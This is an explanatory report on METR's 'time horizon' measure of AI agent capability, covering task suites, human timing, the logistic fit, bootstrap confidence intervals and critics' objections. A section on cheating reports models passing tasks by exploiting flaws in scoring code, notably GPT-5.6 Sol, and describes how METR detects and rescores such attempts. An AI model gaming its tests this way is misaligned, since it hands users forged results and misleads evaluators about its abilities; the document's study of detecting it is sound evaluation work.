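# Time horizons: measuring AI autonomy by the length of tasks, and how certain the estimates are

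## What a task-length measure of AI ability is

A time horizon measures what an AI system can do, stated as a length of human working time. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since published horizons for dozens of language models. METR tests the models as agents, which means that software called a scaffold gives each model tools and runs it in a loop. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

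### Why ordinary benchmarks yield no long trend

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and it stays informative only while models get a fair share of it wrong. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge released in 2020. Random guessing scores 25% on it, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, and GPT-3, the best model at the time, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, close enough together that chance could explain the differences. AI companies stopped reporting MMLU scores after the test reached this state, which researchers call saturation.

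When models saturate a test, the usual response is to write a harder one. Humanity's Last Exam, which shares an author with MMLU, came out in early 2025, when the best model scored 13.4%. By April 2026 the best score was 44.7%, and Lee guessed that saturation might begin within another year or two. But nobody knows how many points on one of these exams equal a point on the other. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, notes that someone with the speech recognition scores of 2013 could have guessed those of 2015, but not that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. Nor can anyone forecast the systems of 2035 by extrapolating scores, because no one has yet written a test hard enough for them.

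Another problem is that the designers of these tests often select questions because current models fail them, as Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced time horizons. This keeps the tests useful for longer, but it biases any comparison with people.

### Human time and the two horizons

METR addressed this by timing people. It uses a task's human time, which is how long a skilled person needs to complete it, as a proxy for the task's difficulty. For many tasks, METR pays professionals, known as baseliners, to attempt them under timed conditions; for others, it relies on estimates. The tasks in the original suite ranged from 1 second to 30 hours. They included picking out the shell script from a list of four file names (3 seconds), fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes), writing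 a script to convert data from one format to another (56 minutes) and rewriting a trading simulator to run far faster on graphics chips (8 hours). No single existing benchmark was both easy enough to measure GPT-2's ability and hard enough to challenge the models of 2025, but human time gave METR a common scale for combining several benchmarks.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a common measure for very different kinds of task. The measure is rough. Capable models have failed some spatial puzzles that people solve in moments, while other jobs that would take a person a very long time are easy for a model. Within METR's tasks, though, human time predicted models' success well. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the models of early 2025 succeeded almost always on tasks under 4 minutes and less than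 10% of the time on tasks over about 4 hours.

Because success declines as tasks get longer, METR can fit a falling curve for each model (a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time) that gives the probability of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is where it crosses 80%. The 80% horizon is always much shorter. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, took from METR's report on the model. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across the models they tested.

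The critic Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that reliability is the central weakness of generative AI and that a 50% success threshold does not address it. He is right for anyone who plans to hand over work without checking it, and even an 80% threshold is lenient for that purpose. METR stops at 80% for a practical reason, which it explains in the questions and answers on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could then spoil the result.

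The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average over tasks, and a model may succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, which is close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So if it fails at a task of this length, a user cannot count on a second try to fix it.

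### What a confidence interval is

Every time horizon is an estimate from a limited number of tasks, and a different sample of tasks would have produced a different number. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that shows how much it might have varied. If one repeated the whole study many times with new samples and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. METR cannot create a new set of tasks for each repetition, so it simulates new samples by redrawing at random from the tasks and attempts it already has.

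For GPT-5 on the original suite, the interval ran from 1 hour 8 minutes to 4 hours 41 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, Lee reports an estimate of about 12 hours and an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is so high because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few that it failed. METR needs such failures to put an upper limit on a model's ability. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

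An interval of this kind accounts for little besides sampling error. If the human times are wrong or the tasks are unrepresentative, the true figure can lie well outside it.

### The headline series

The best-known horizons come from three task suites: the original of March 2025 (TH1), a revision of January 2026 (TH1.1) and a new suite of November 2026 with much longer tasks (TH2). METR (2026), which announced the January revision, gives intervals for the earlier models. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) gives a horizon of roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR published that result in May 2026 and warned that it could not measure reliably beyond that length. The newest entry, for GPT-6 Astra, is based on press reports. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the figure on this model,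 which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Suite | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 2 seconds | — | TH1 | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | TH1.1 | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min | TH1 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | TH1.1 | Lee |
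| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (measured) | at least 16 hours | unreliable above 16 hours | TH1.1 | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | — | TH2 | Faisal |

The increase from 2 seconds to a 40-hour week is a factor of 72,000, or about 16 doublings in seven years. METR first estimated a doubling time of seven months, and more recent estimates are shorter. However, the rows are not strictly comparable. Moving from METR's original task suite to the January revision raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, though neither model had changed. Such shifts are small relative to a factor of 72,000 but significant when comparing two neighbouring models.

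The series also shows that a measure designed to avoid saturation can still saturate. When this happens, the interval around the estimate widens until the estimate means little more than "long", whereas scores on a conventional benchmark bunch just below the maximum. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* describes the benchmark as having run out after the spring of 2026, about a year after METR introduced it.

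### Three common misreadings

People misread the chart often enough that METR answers the usual mistakes on its results page.

A horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI runs unattended. An agent typically finishes a task several times faster than a person would, partly because it writes code in one go and looks up less. An agent could also spend all night stuck on a simple task, and that would not lengthen its horizon. Even careful accounts blur this distinction. A New York Times report that The Indian Express reprinted in April 2026 introduced the time-horizon chart in terms of how long an agent can work before it gets stuck.

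METR also doesn't count many short tasks as one long task. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Searching ten million words of text for a few facts is likewise a short task repeated many times. Such work can be split among many people, or many copies of a model, without any of them needing to know what the others found. METR uses "task" to mean a coherent piece of work that is hard to divide in this way. Its example is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

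The third mistake is to assume that "human time" means the time taken by someone who already knows the project. METR's baseliners have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended leading universities, but they start with no knowledge of the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. When Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix issues in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and AI agents' success fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. An employer who equates an 8-hour horizon with a day's output from an experienced employee is therefore likely to overrate the system. METR adds that most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score, so an 8-hour horizon does not imply that AI can automate jobs made up of 8-hour days.

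### METR and the audience for its chart

METR became a separate organisation in 2023, when its staff left another AI safety nonprofit to offer outside evaluations of leading models. It had about 30 people in April 2026. Its chief executive and co-founder, Beth Barnes, previously did safety research at OpenAI. Private philanthropies provide most of its funding, and the large AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash.

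Critics doubt that METR is independent enough to act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Independence is less of a concern for the time horizons of public models, because METR releases its data and analysis code and outsiders can recompute the figures.

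AI companies and investors rely on time-horizon estimates. The New York Times reports that companies compete for the top horizon and that investors study the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off. It calls the quip that the chart is holding up the global stock market only a slight exaggeration. The estimates also reach governments. In October 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, presented an update to the International AI Safety Report, which is backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Its evidence of rapid progress included the rise in the 50% horizon from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August of that year. Developers have also promised to match their safeguards to measured capabilities, and time horizons are one possible measure.

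Some readers think this attention is undeserved. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are contrived, that the human sample is small and biased, and that the benchmark offers almost no guidance on whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR accepts much of the criticism about realism. These faults weaken conclusions about the wider economy drawn from time horizons far more than they weaken the finding that later models solve harder tasks than earlier ones.

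Researchers have since gathered evidence on horizons in several ways, including new benchmark experiments and statistical reanalysis of existing results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's most recent experiments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without running any model, and drops METR's assumption about how a task's difficulty grows with the time it takes a human.

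Developers also report results for their own models, and the scaffold can affect those results as much as the model does. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with a scaffold unavailable to rival developers and 62.7% with the standard one.

Records of real work are the newest kind of evidence, and they give much lower figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Taken at face value, that puts the 50% horizon at a few hours at most, while METR's benchmark put GPT-6 Astra at about a work week that same autumn. The two figures don't contradict each other outright, because they describe different tasks and OpenAI estimated both the successes and the human times. But forecasters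 who use only one of them will expect a very different pace of automation depending on which they use.

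## How the tasks are built and timed

METR's figures depend on which tasks it uses and how long people take to complete them. For the original March 2025 suite, Kwa and colleagues combined 170 tasks from three sources.

| Source | Tasks | Human time per task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the file most likely to contain a password from a list of four |
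| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Search a folder of research papers for a number that one report gives |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Restore a language model after someone has shuffled its embeddings, the numbers that represent each word |

### What the three sources contain

Nearly all the tasks longer than a minute come from HCAST. Each has written instructions, some starting files such as code or data, and a program that scores the result. METR aimed for realistic tasks that someone with a few years of professional experience could do. Most are in cybersecurity, machine learning and software engineering, and an agent can complete all of them by typing text commands. The 97 tasks fall into 46 families of similar problems. In one family, for example, the tasks are to make crossword puzzles of different sizes.

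The folder search in the table shows that a task that takes people longer can be easier for a model. People needed 24 minutes for the original version, and 53 minutes after METR gave the files and folders meaningless names and removed the report's name from the question. OpenAI's model o1 succeeded in 34% of attempts at the original version and 50% at the scrambled one. In the original version, it often searched for the report's name exactly as the question gave it, found nothing because the file used a slightly different name, and guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked through the folder properly. This result comes from only one task and one model.

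METR wrote the SWAA questions because HCAST has no tasks shorter than about a minute, and models from before 2023 failed almost all of them. Without very short tasks, GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have no horizon, and the trend would start in 2023. Some questions ask for a decision, such as which team in a company should investigate an alert. Others ask for a missing word of code or a simple sum. Staff wrote the questions before running any model on them, so that they could not favour ones that models found easy or hard. They started with 71 and dropped five that more than one person had got wrong.

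These questions are the weakest part of the suite. METR (2026), a note on the measure's limitations by one of the original paper's main authors, rates them below some existing easy benchmarks. The note argues that their quality hardly matters, because the long-run trend looks much the same whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds. Most SWAA tasks take 2 to 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take over 4 minutes, so the suite also gives little information about horizons in between.

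RE-Bench tasks are small machine learning research projects with no natural finishing point. One is to build a text-prediction model without using division or exponentiation, and the score depends on how well the model predicts. METR gave people eight hours and asked them to score as high as they could. It then set the pass mark at the average score of those who had worked for seven to nine hours. The eight-hour human time is therefore a limit that METR chose, and METR measured how much people achieved within it. They could use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the pass mark in 4% of attempts and OpenAI's o3 in 40%.

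### How METR times people

Witkin, drawing on the paper that introduced HCAST, reports that 140 baseliners made 563 attempts. METR found the baseliners mainly through its staff's professional contacts.

Baseliners work in the same computing environment as the AI agents and generally get the same instructions and tools. On HCAST tasks, they also have a target score to reach. METR asks baseliners to finish as quickly as they can, records their screens and audio, and reviews the recordings for cheating, including the use of AI tools where the rules forbid them.

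Baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Everyone who succeeded at a task got a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time all baseliners spent on it. The fastest person to succeed got a further bonus of their full hourly rate times that average.

This procedure would have been too clumsy for SWAA because the ordinary set-up adds a few seconds to tens of seconds to each attempt. METR employees instead answered its questions in a web app that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer. METR collected three or four timings per question.

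Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts across the three sources, which took 2,529 hours in total. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at SWAA questions but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's human time, and leaving out the failures matters a good deal because there are so many of them.

Suppose four people attempt a task. Three succeed, in 1, 2 and 4 hours, and the fourth gives up after 6. METR ignores the failed attempt and takes the geometric mean of the three successful times (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4), which gives a human time of 2 hours. Their ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. The fourth person would have needed at least 6 hours to finish, and counting that attempt as a 6-hour success would raise the geometric mean to about 2 hours 38 minutes.

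Kwa and colleagues use a geometric mean because, on any given task, people are about as likely to take twice the usual time as half of it. A few slow people pull an ordinary average upwards, but in a geometric mean double and half cancel out. They also report that the geometric mean predicts models' success better. According to the January note, ordinary averages would make the human times about 25% longer.

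Leaving out failures is harder to defend, and METR gives two reasons for it. Estimating how the chance of success grows with time spent would take far more attempts per task than METR could afford. Many people also failed because they lacked expertise in the particular task, got bored or were interrupted, and these reasons don't apply to a model. The pay scheme added to the failures, since a stuck contractor could earn more by guessing or by giving up and moving on to another task.

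Still, some of those people failed because the task was hard, and leaving them out makes the task look shorter than it is. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to be largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. They point out that it would lead METR to understate what models can do. They also tried scoring the baseliners as they score models, counting failures, and got a human time horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR had paid for up to eight hours per task. They consider that figure artificially low, for the reasons above. Even so, it means that a model with a two-hour horizon has not simply matched a person who has two hours to spend.

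### How much METR measured and how much it estimated

Some tasks have no usable human time. In the original suite, METR relied on researchers' estimates for 21 tasks. The share is larger in TH1.1, the January 2026 revision. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four human attempts at each of the 228 tasks, but obtained no valid measurement for 29% of them (about 66), for instance because too few people succeeded. For those tasks, an expert's value is used instead.

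METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that are eight hours or longer. It paid baseliners for at most eight hours per task, so it could hardly have collected many successful times beyond that point. Cost was also a constraint, since METR had already spent over $150,000 on timing people for the original suite, as one of the paper's authors explained in a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*.

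METR bases its estimates on the times of similar tasks and the length of test runs, in which someone works through a task to check that it is possible, but without the strict timing conditions. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes one such estimate. No baseliner completed the contributor's task, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor vouches for the tester's honesty but not for the payment arrangement. METR's data list 18 hours for the easy version of this task and 10 hours for the hard version, so at least one of the two figures is probably quite inaccurate.

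Estimates can be far off for short tasks too. Kwa and colleagues checked some of the time labels in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to open-source software. Annotators had estimated that four of the repairs would take less than 15 minutes each, but METR's baseliners took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two repairs labelled as one to four hours did take between two and three hours. The annotators assumed an engineer who had already spent a few hours learning the code, so part of the discrepancy comes from familiarity with the code rather than poor estimation.

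When the contributor repeated METR's original analysis without any of the estimated tasks, the trend hardly changed, probably because most of those tasks were too hard for any model of the time. A task that every model fails has little effect on a horizon, whether METR rates it at 10 hours or 18. That no longer holds for models with horizons of ten hours or more, because their results depend on the tasks that nobody has timed.

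### How METR runs the models

METR starts an evaluation on a small development set of tasks that do not count towards the result. It uses them to choose a scaffold and to fix failures unrelated to the model's ability, such as a mismatch between the model and its tools. Keeping these tasks separate reduces the risk of tuning the scaffold to the test.

In the original experiment, the basic scaffold let the model write one command at a time, ran it, and returned the output. This repeated until the model submitted an answer or reached its usage limit. OpenAI's o1 seemed to struggle with tools in this loop, so METR gave it a different scaffold. At each step, o1 proposed six commands and rated each one twice, and the scaffold ran the command with the best average rating. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks getting good performance from o1, and about as long on the first version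 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other models got the same scaffolds with at most small changes, so some may have been capable of more than they showed.

A developer's own scaffold is not necessarily better than METR's default. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with both its default scaffold and Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for its coding models. The model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes with the default and less than an hour with Codex. The task sets were not identical, but METR thought them reasonably comparable. It suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for a different style of work.

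Once the scaffold is ready, METR runs the model several times on every task in the test set, starting afresh each time. It made about eight attempts per task in the original experiment and now makes six. The roughly 1,000 attempts should take about a day in total, but in practice an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure fails, tasks need repair, and people have to check the results.

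Each attempt has a time limit and a limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. If the token limit were too low, the model would seem less capable than it is. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest limit METR had used up to then, but its performance improved little beyond 5 million. METR could also have afforded higher limits in the original experiment, because more than 80% of the successful attempts cost less than a tenth of what a well-paid engineer would have earned for the same task.

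### Attempts that pass by cheating

Because a program does the scoring, a model can sometimes pass without doing the work, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring code. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several human reviewers then examine the suspicious attempts. If the cheating is clear, they change the pass to a fail.

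Counting GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's cheating attempts as successes would have raised its horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. Faulty tasks can also lower a result. METR reviewed many of the failed attempts by an earlier version of this model and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or required tools the agent didn't have. Leaving those tasks out gave a horizon of 3 hours 28 minutes. METR kept the original figure because looking for faults only among failed attempts can only raise a horizon.

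The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated cheating. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Its usual rule, which counts cheating attempts as failures, gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them removed the data for several of the longest tasks and, as R&D World reports, gave an estimate of 71 hours with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

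The usual rule is the most sensible of the three for most purposes, since a forged test result is useless to someone who asked for working software. But it probably underestimates the time horizon of a model that cheats often, because the model may have been able to complete some of those tasks without cheating.

### Who the baseliners stand for

Witkin considers the human times so poor that no analysis can fix the benchmark. One of Witkin's objections is that the sample cannot represent software engineers in general, let alone the "humans" in METR's public summaries. METR had about three successful times per task, many from the same people, whom it had recruited largely through its own staff.

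This criticism of the wording is fair. Three timings also cannot give a very precise human time for any one task, although random errors of this sort partly cancel out over a whole suite. A bias shared by all the baseliners would not cancel out, but its direction is unclear. Kwa and colleagues believe their baseliners were more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the human times too short to represent an average engineer. The January note adds that the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still.

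Witkin also objects to paying people by the hour when the aim is to measure how long they take. The speed bonus went only to the fastest person, so in Witkin's view the average baseliner still earned more by going slowly.

The speed bonus can roughly offset the extra pay from working slowly. Someone paid $80 an hour earns another $80 by taking an extra hour. On a task that takes people three hours on average, the bonus would be $240, so an equal chance of winning it among three or four people is worth $60 to $80. A contractor with other paid tasks waiting gains even less by working slowly. But the scheme gives people who expect to be slow no reason to hurry, so it may have lengthened some times. Kwa and colleagues worried about the opposite effect, that it encouraged people to give up too soon.

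Witkin's best evidence is METR's own finding that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to repair its code. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes. Witkin concludes that the human times are almost certainly inflated, and with them the reported abilities of the models. If someone who knows the work could do a "five-hour" task in one hour, a model that completes it has replaced one hour of that person's labour.

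Witkin writes that METR gave no comment before the essay was published, but METR has answered the point elsewhere. On its results page, METR concedes that the human times probably overstate how long an expert would need in everyday work. It defends the comparison with a newcomer by arguing that the model has just as little context. The experiment on METR's code gives this some support, because the contractors' times predicted the models' results better than the maintainers' times did. The easiest repair for the maintainers, adding simple comments to ten files, took them less than five minutes. It took a baseliner 93 minutes, and the models failed in about 30 attempts.

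The experiment was small, with both times available for only four repairs. The factor of 5 to 18 also can't be applied directly to the suite, because the repairs came from a working codebase full of things that only its maintainers knew, whereas METR designs its benchmark tasks to need little background. The tasks still need some background knowledge. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that baseliners spent more than a quarter of their time looking up or recalling relevant information. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners often spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

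METR and Witkin agree on most of the facts but disagree about which person a model should be compared with. They also disagree about the trend. If all the times were too long by the same factor, every horizon would shrink and the doubling time would stay the same. Witkin doubts that the error is uniform, because a specialist may save little time on a short task and a great deal on a long one. In that case, the long tasks are shorter than METR thinks and progress has been slower. The January note replies that the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even an error that grows with length would change the long-run doubling time very little. It expresses less confidence about the apparent acceleration in 2025, which depends more heavily on the long tasks, most of which METR did not time.

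## How a horizon and its confidence interval are calculated

Once METR has a human time for every task and a record of an AI system's passes and failures, it reduces the system's results to two numbers, a horizon and a slope. It calculates them from that system's attempts alone, so adding a new model to the chart doesn't change the results for the others. The calculation doesn't use release dates either. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, this means the exponential rise on METR's chart is a finding and not something built into the method.

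### The success curve

METR counts every attempt as a pass or a failure, even on tasks that give partial scores. This lowers the estimated horizons, because on most tasks it is easier to average a score of 50% than to match a person's performance in half of the attempts. When Kwa and colleagues used the partial scores directly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of nearly two hours instead of 59 minutes.

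METR then assumes that a system's probability of success, p, depends on a task's human time, t, in the following way:

p = σ(slope × (log h − log t))

σ is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The logarithms are natural. When t equals h, the difference between the logarithms is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon.

The same equation is easier to read in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

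p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^slope

Each doubling of the human time divides the odds of success by 2^slope. A steep slope means the system goes from nearly always passing to nearly always failing over a narrow range of task lengths.

To fit the curve, METR looks for the h and slope that make the observed results most probable. In practice, it maximises this sum over all the tasks:

w × [S × log p + (1 − S) × log(1 − p)]

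S is the share of attempts that the system passed, p is the success rate the curve predicts, and w is the task's weight. The logarithms penalize confident errors heavily. The penalty for a failure is 0.7 points if the curve predicted a 50% chance of success and 6.9 points if it predicted 99.9%.

The weights keep large task families from dominating. According to METR's March 2026 note on the model, the TH1.1 suite has about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks each. Each task in a family of size n gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 crossword puzzles counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between treating the puzzles as 16 separate pieces of evidence and treating them as one. Leaving the weights out changes the horizons by less than 10%.

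The method resembles item response theory, a set of statistical techniques for analysing exams. Exam statisticians usually infer a question's difficulty from who gets it right, whereas METR sets each task's difficulty in advance, based on how long it takes humans. This gives the result a unit that people understand, but the statistical model can't account for two one-hour tasks differing greatly in difficulty for an AI.

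### From the curve to any horizon

The curve gives a horizon for any success rate. Turning the odds equation upside down gives 1/p − 1 = (t / h)^slope. Raising both sides to the power 1/slope and multiplying by h then gives the human time at which the system succeeds with probability p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/slope)

For p = 0.5, the bracketed term equals 1, so the horizon is h. For p = 0.8, the term equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/slope).

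If a system has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.7, its odds of success on a one-hour task are 4^0.7, or about 2.6 to 1, which is a probability of 73%. Its 80% horizon is 4 × (1/4)^(1/0.7) hours, or about 33 minutes.

| Human time | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 87% |
| 33 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 73% |
| 2 hours | 62% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 38% |
| 30 hours | 20% |

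This system's success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer. It fails at more than a tenth of the tasks that take a person 15 minutes and still completes a fifth of those that take 30 hours.

Real slopes are often somewhat steeper. GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% horizon of 25 minutes imply a slope of about 0.8. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length on the original suite, or about 0.87 on the scale used here. At that slope, the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, which is consistent with the four to six times that Kwa and colleagues found.

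A horizon means little when the slope is very shallow. METR excludes a benchmark from its main comparison across domains if more than half of the models have a slope below 0.25 per doubling. At that slope, the 80% horizon would be nearly 50 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and knowing a task's length would hardly help predict whether the system could do it.

### How distant results move the horizon

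The fitted curve summarises results on tasks from one second to 30 hours with only two numbers, so a system's results on tasks much shorter or longer than its horizon can shift the estimate. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, yet had a horizon of 59 minutes. It had failed every task between two and four hours long, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

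The post treats this as a sign of a bad fit, and the curve does describe both ranges poorly. But the 60% figure was itself uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. A horizon read directly from such small groups of tasks would vary even more.

Results on very short tasks also matter, and better results can lower the 50% horizon. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to passes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Models occasionally fail trivial tasks, and the logistic curve can only allow for these failures by becoming shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without them, the curve could fall more steeply, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Other types of curve are less sensitive to these failures.

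### The hierarchical bootstrap

A full evaluation produces over a thousand attempts, but they are not independent, so the confidence interval is wider than it would be if they were. GPT-5, for instance, got the same result on every attempt at about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon. If every attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts at the same task would all have agreed only about 3% of the time.

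Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole suite. When a system attempted a task several times, it got the same result every time in 83% of cases. The fitted curves predict about 60% if attempts are independent. Repeating a task therefore adds little information compared with adding a new one, especially one from a new family, since results within a family tend to be correlated.

METR reflects this with a hierarchical bootstrap, which redraws the data at three levels. For each AI system, the procedure runs as follows:

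1. Draw task families at random from the suite until there are as many as before. Each draw is from the full list, so some families come up two or three times and more than a third do not come up at all.
2. Within each chosen family, draw tasks in the same way.
3. For each chosen task, draw from the system's attempts in the same way.
4. Recalculate the weights, fit a new curve and record its horizon.
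5. Repeat many times (10,000 in the original paper), sort the horizons and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% confidence interval.

For GPT-5, the interval ran from half to about twice the estimate. METR says a factor of about two in each direction has historically been typical.

### What the interval leaves out

The bootstrap accounts for the uncertainty that comes from which task families, tasks and attempts METR happened to use. METR regards the selection of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in its results. The interval doesn't include several other sources of error, because they stay the same in every redraw.

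Resampling does not account for errors in the recorded human times. If METR has wrongly recorded a task as taking 18 hours, it counts as an 18-hour task in every new sample that includes it. METR estimates that 80% of individual baseliners' times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four.

The procedure also uses the same curve shape, a logistic curve, every time. It doesn't vary decisions such as how to count cheating either. Counting cheating differently moved GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate from about 11 hours to more than 270.

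Resampling tasks from a suite also cannot add kinds of tasks that the suite lacks. Every task in the suite is self-contained, and none requires working with other people. METR has measured horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight.

METR found that its estimates generally stayed within the published intervals when it made reasonable changes to its analysis. This is reassuring about the analysis, but the estimates stayed within the intervals partly because the intervals are so wide.

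### The mistake in the Opus 4.6 estimate

In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. On 3 March, it corrected a mistake in its calculation, and the estimate fell to 11 hours 59 minutes, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The mistake was in the regularisation, a penalty that statisticians add to a fit to keep its parameters from taking extreme values. METR's code had been maximising

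10 × (the weighted sum above) − slope²

instead of the weighted sum alone. The penalty made steep slopes costly, so every curve came out slightly too shallow.

For a strong system, a curve that is too shallow inflates the 50% horizon. Suppose the example system with a 4-hour horizon keeps its 73% success rate at one hour, but the slope drops from 0.7 to 0.6. The curve then falls more slowly as tasks get longer than one hour, and it reaches 50% at about 5 hours instead of 4. It also rises more slowly as tasks get shorter than one hour, so the 80% horizon shrinks from 33 minutes to 30.

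Most of a weak system's results are on tasks too long for it, so flattening its curve tends to lower the 50% horizon instead. METR found both effects. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models' horizons. The mistake had also lowered 80% horizons for all models. METR's code still contains the penalty, but with the 10 replaced by 100,000, which makes it negligible.

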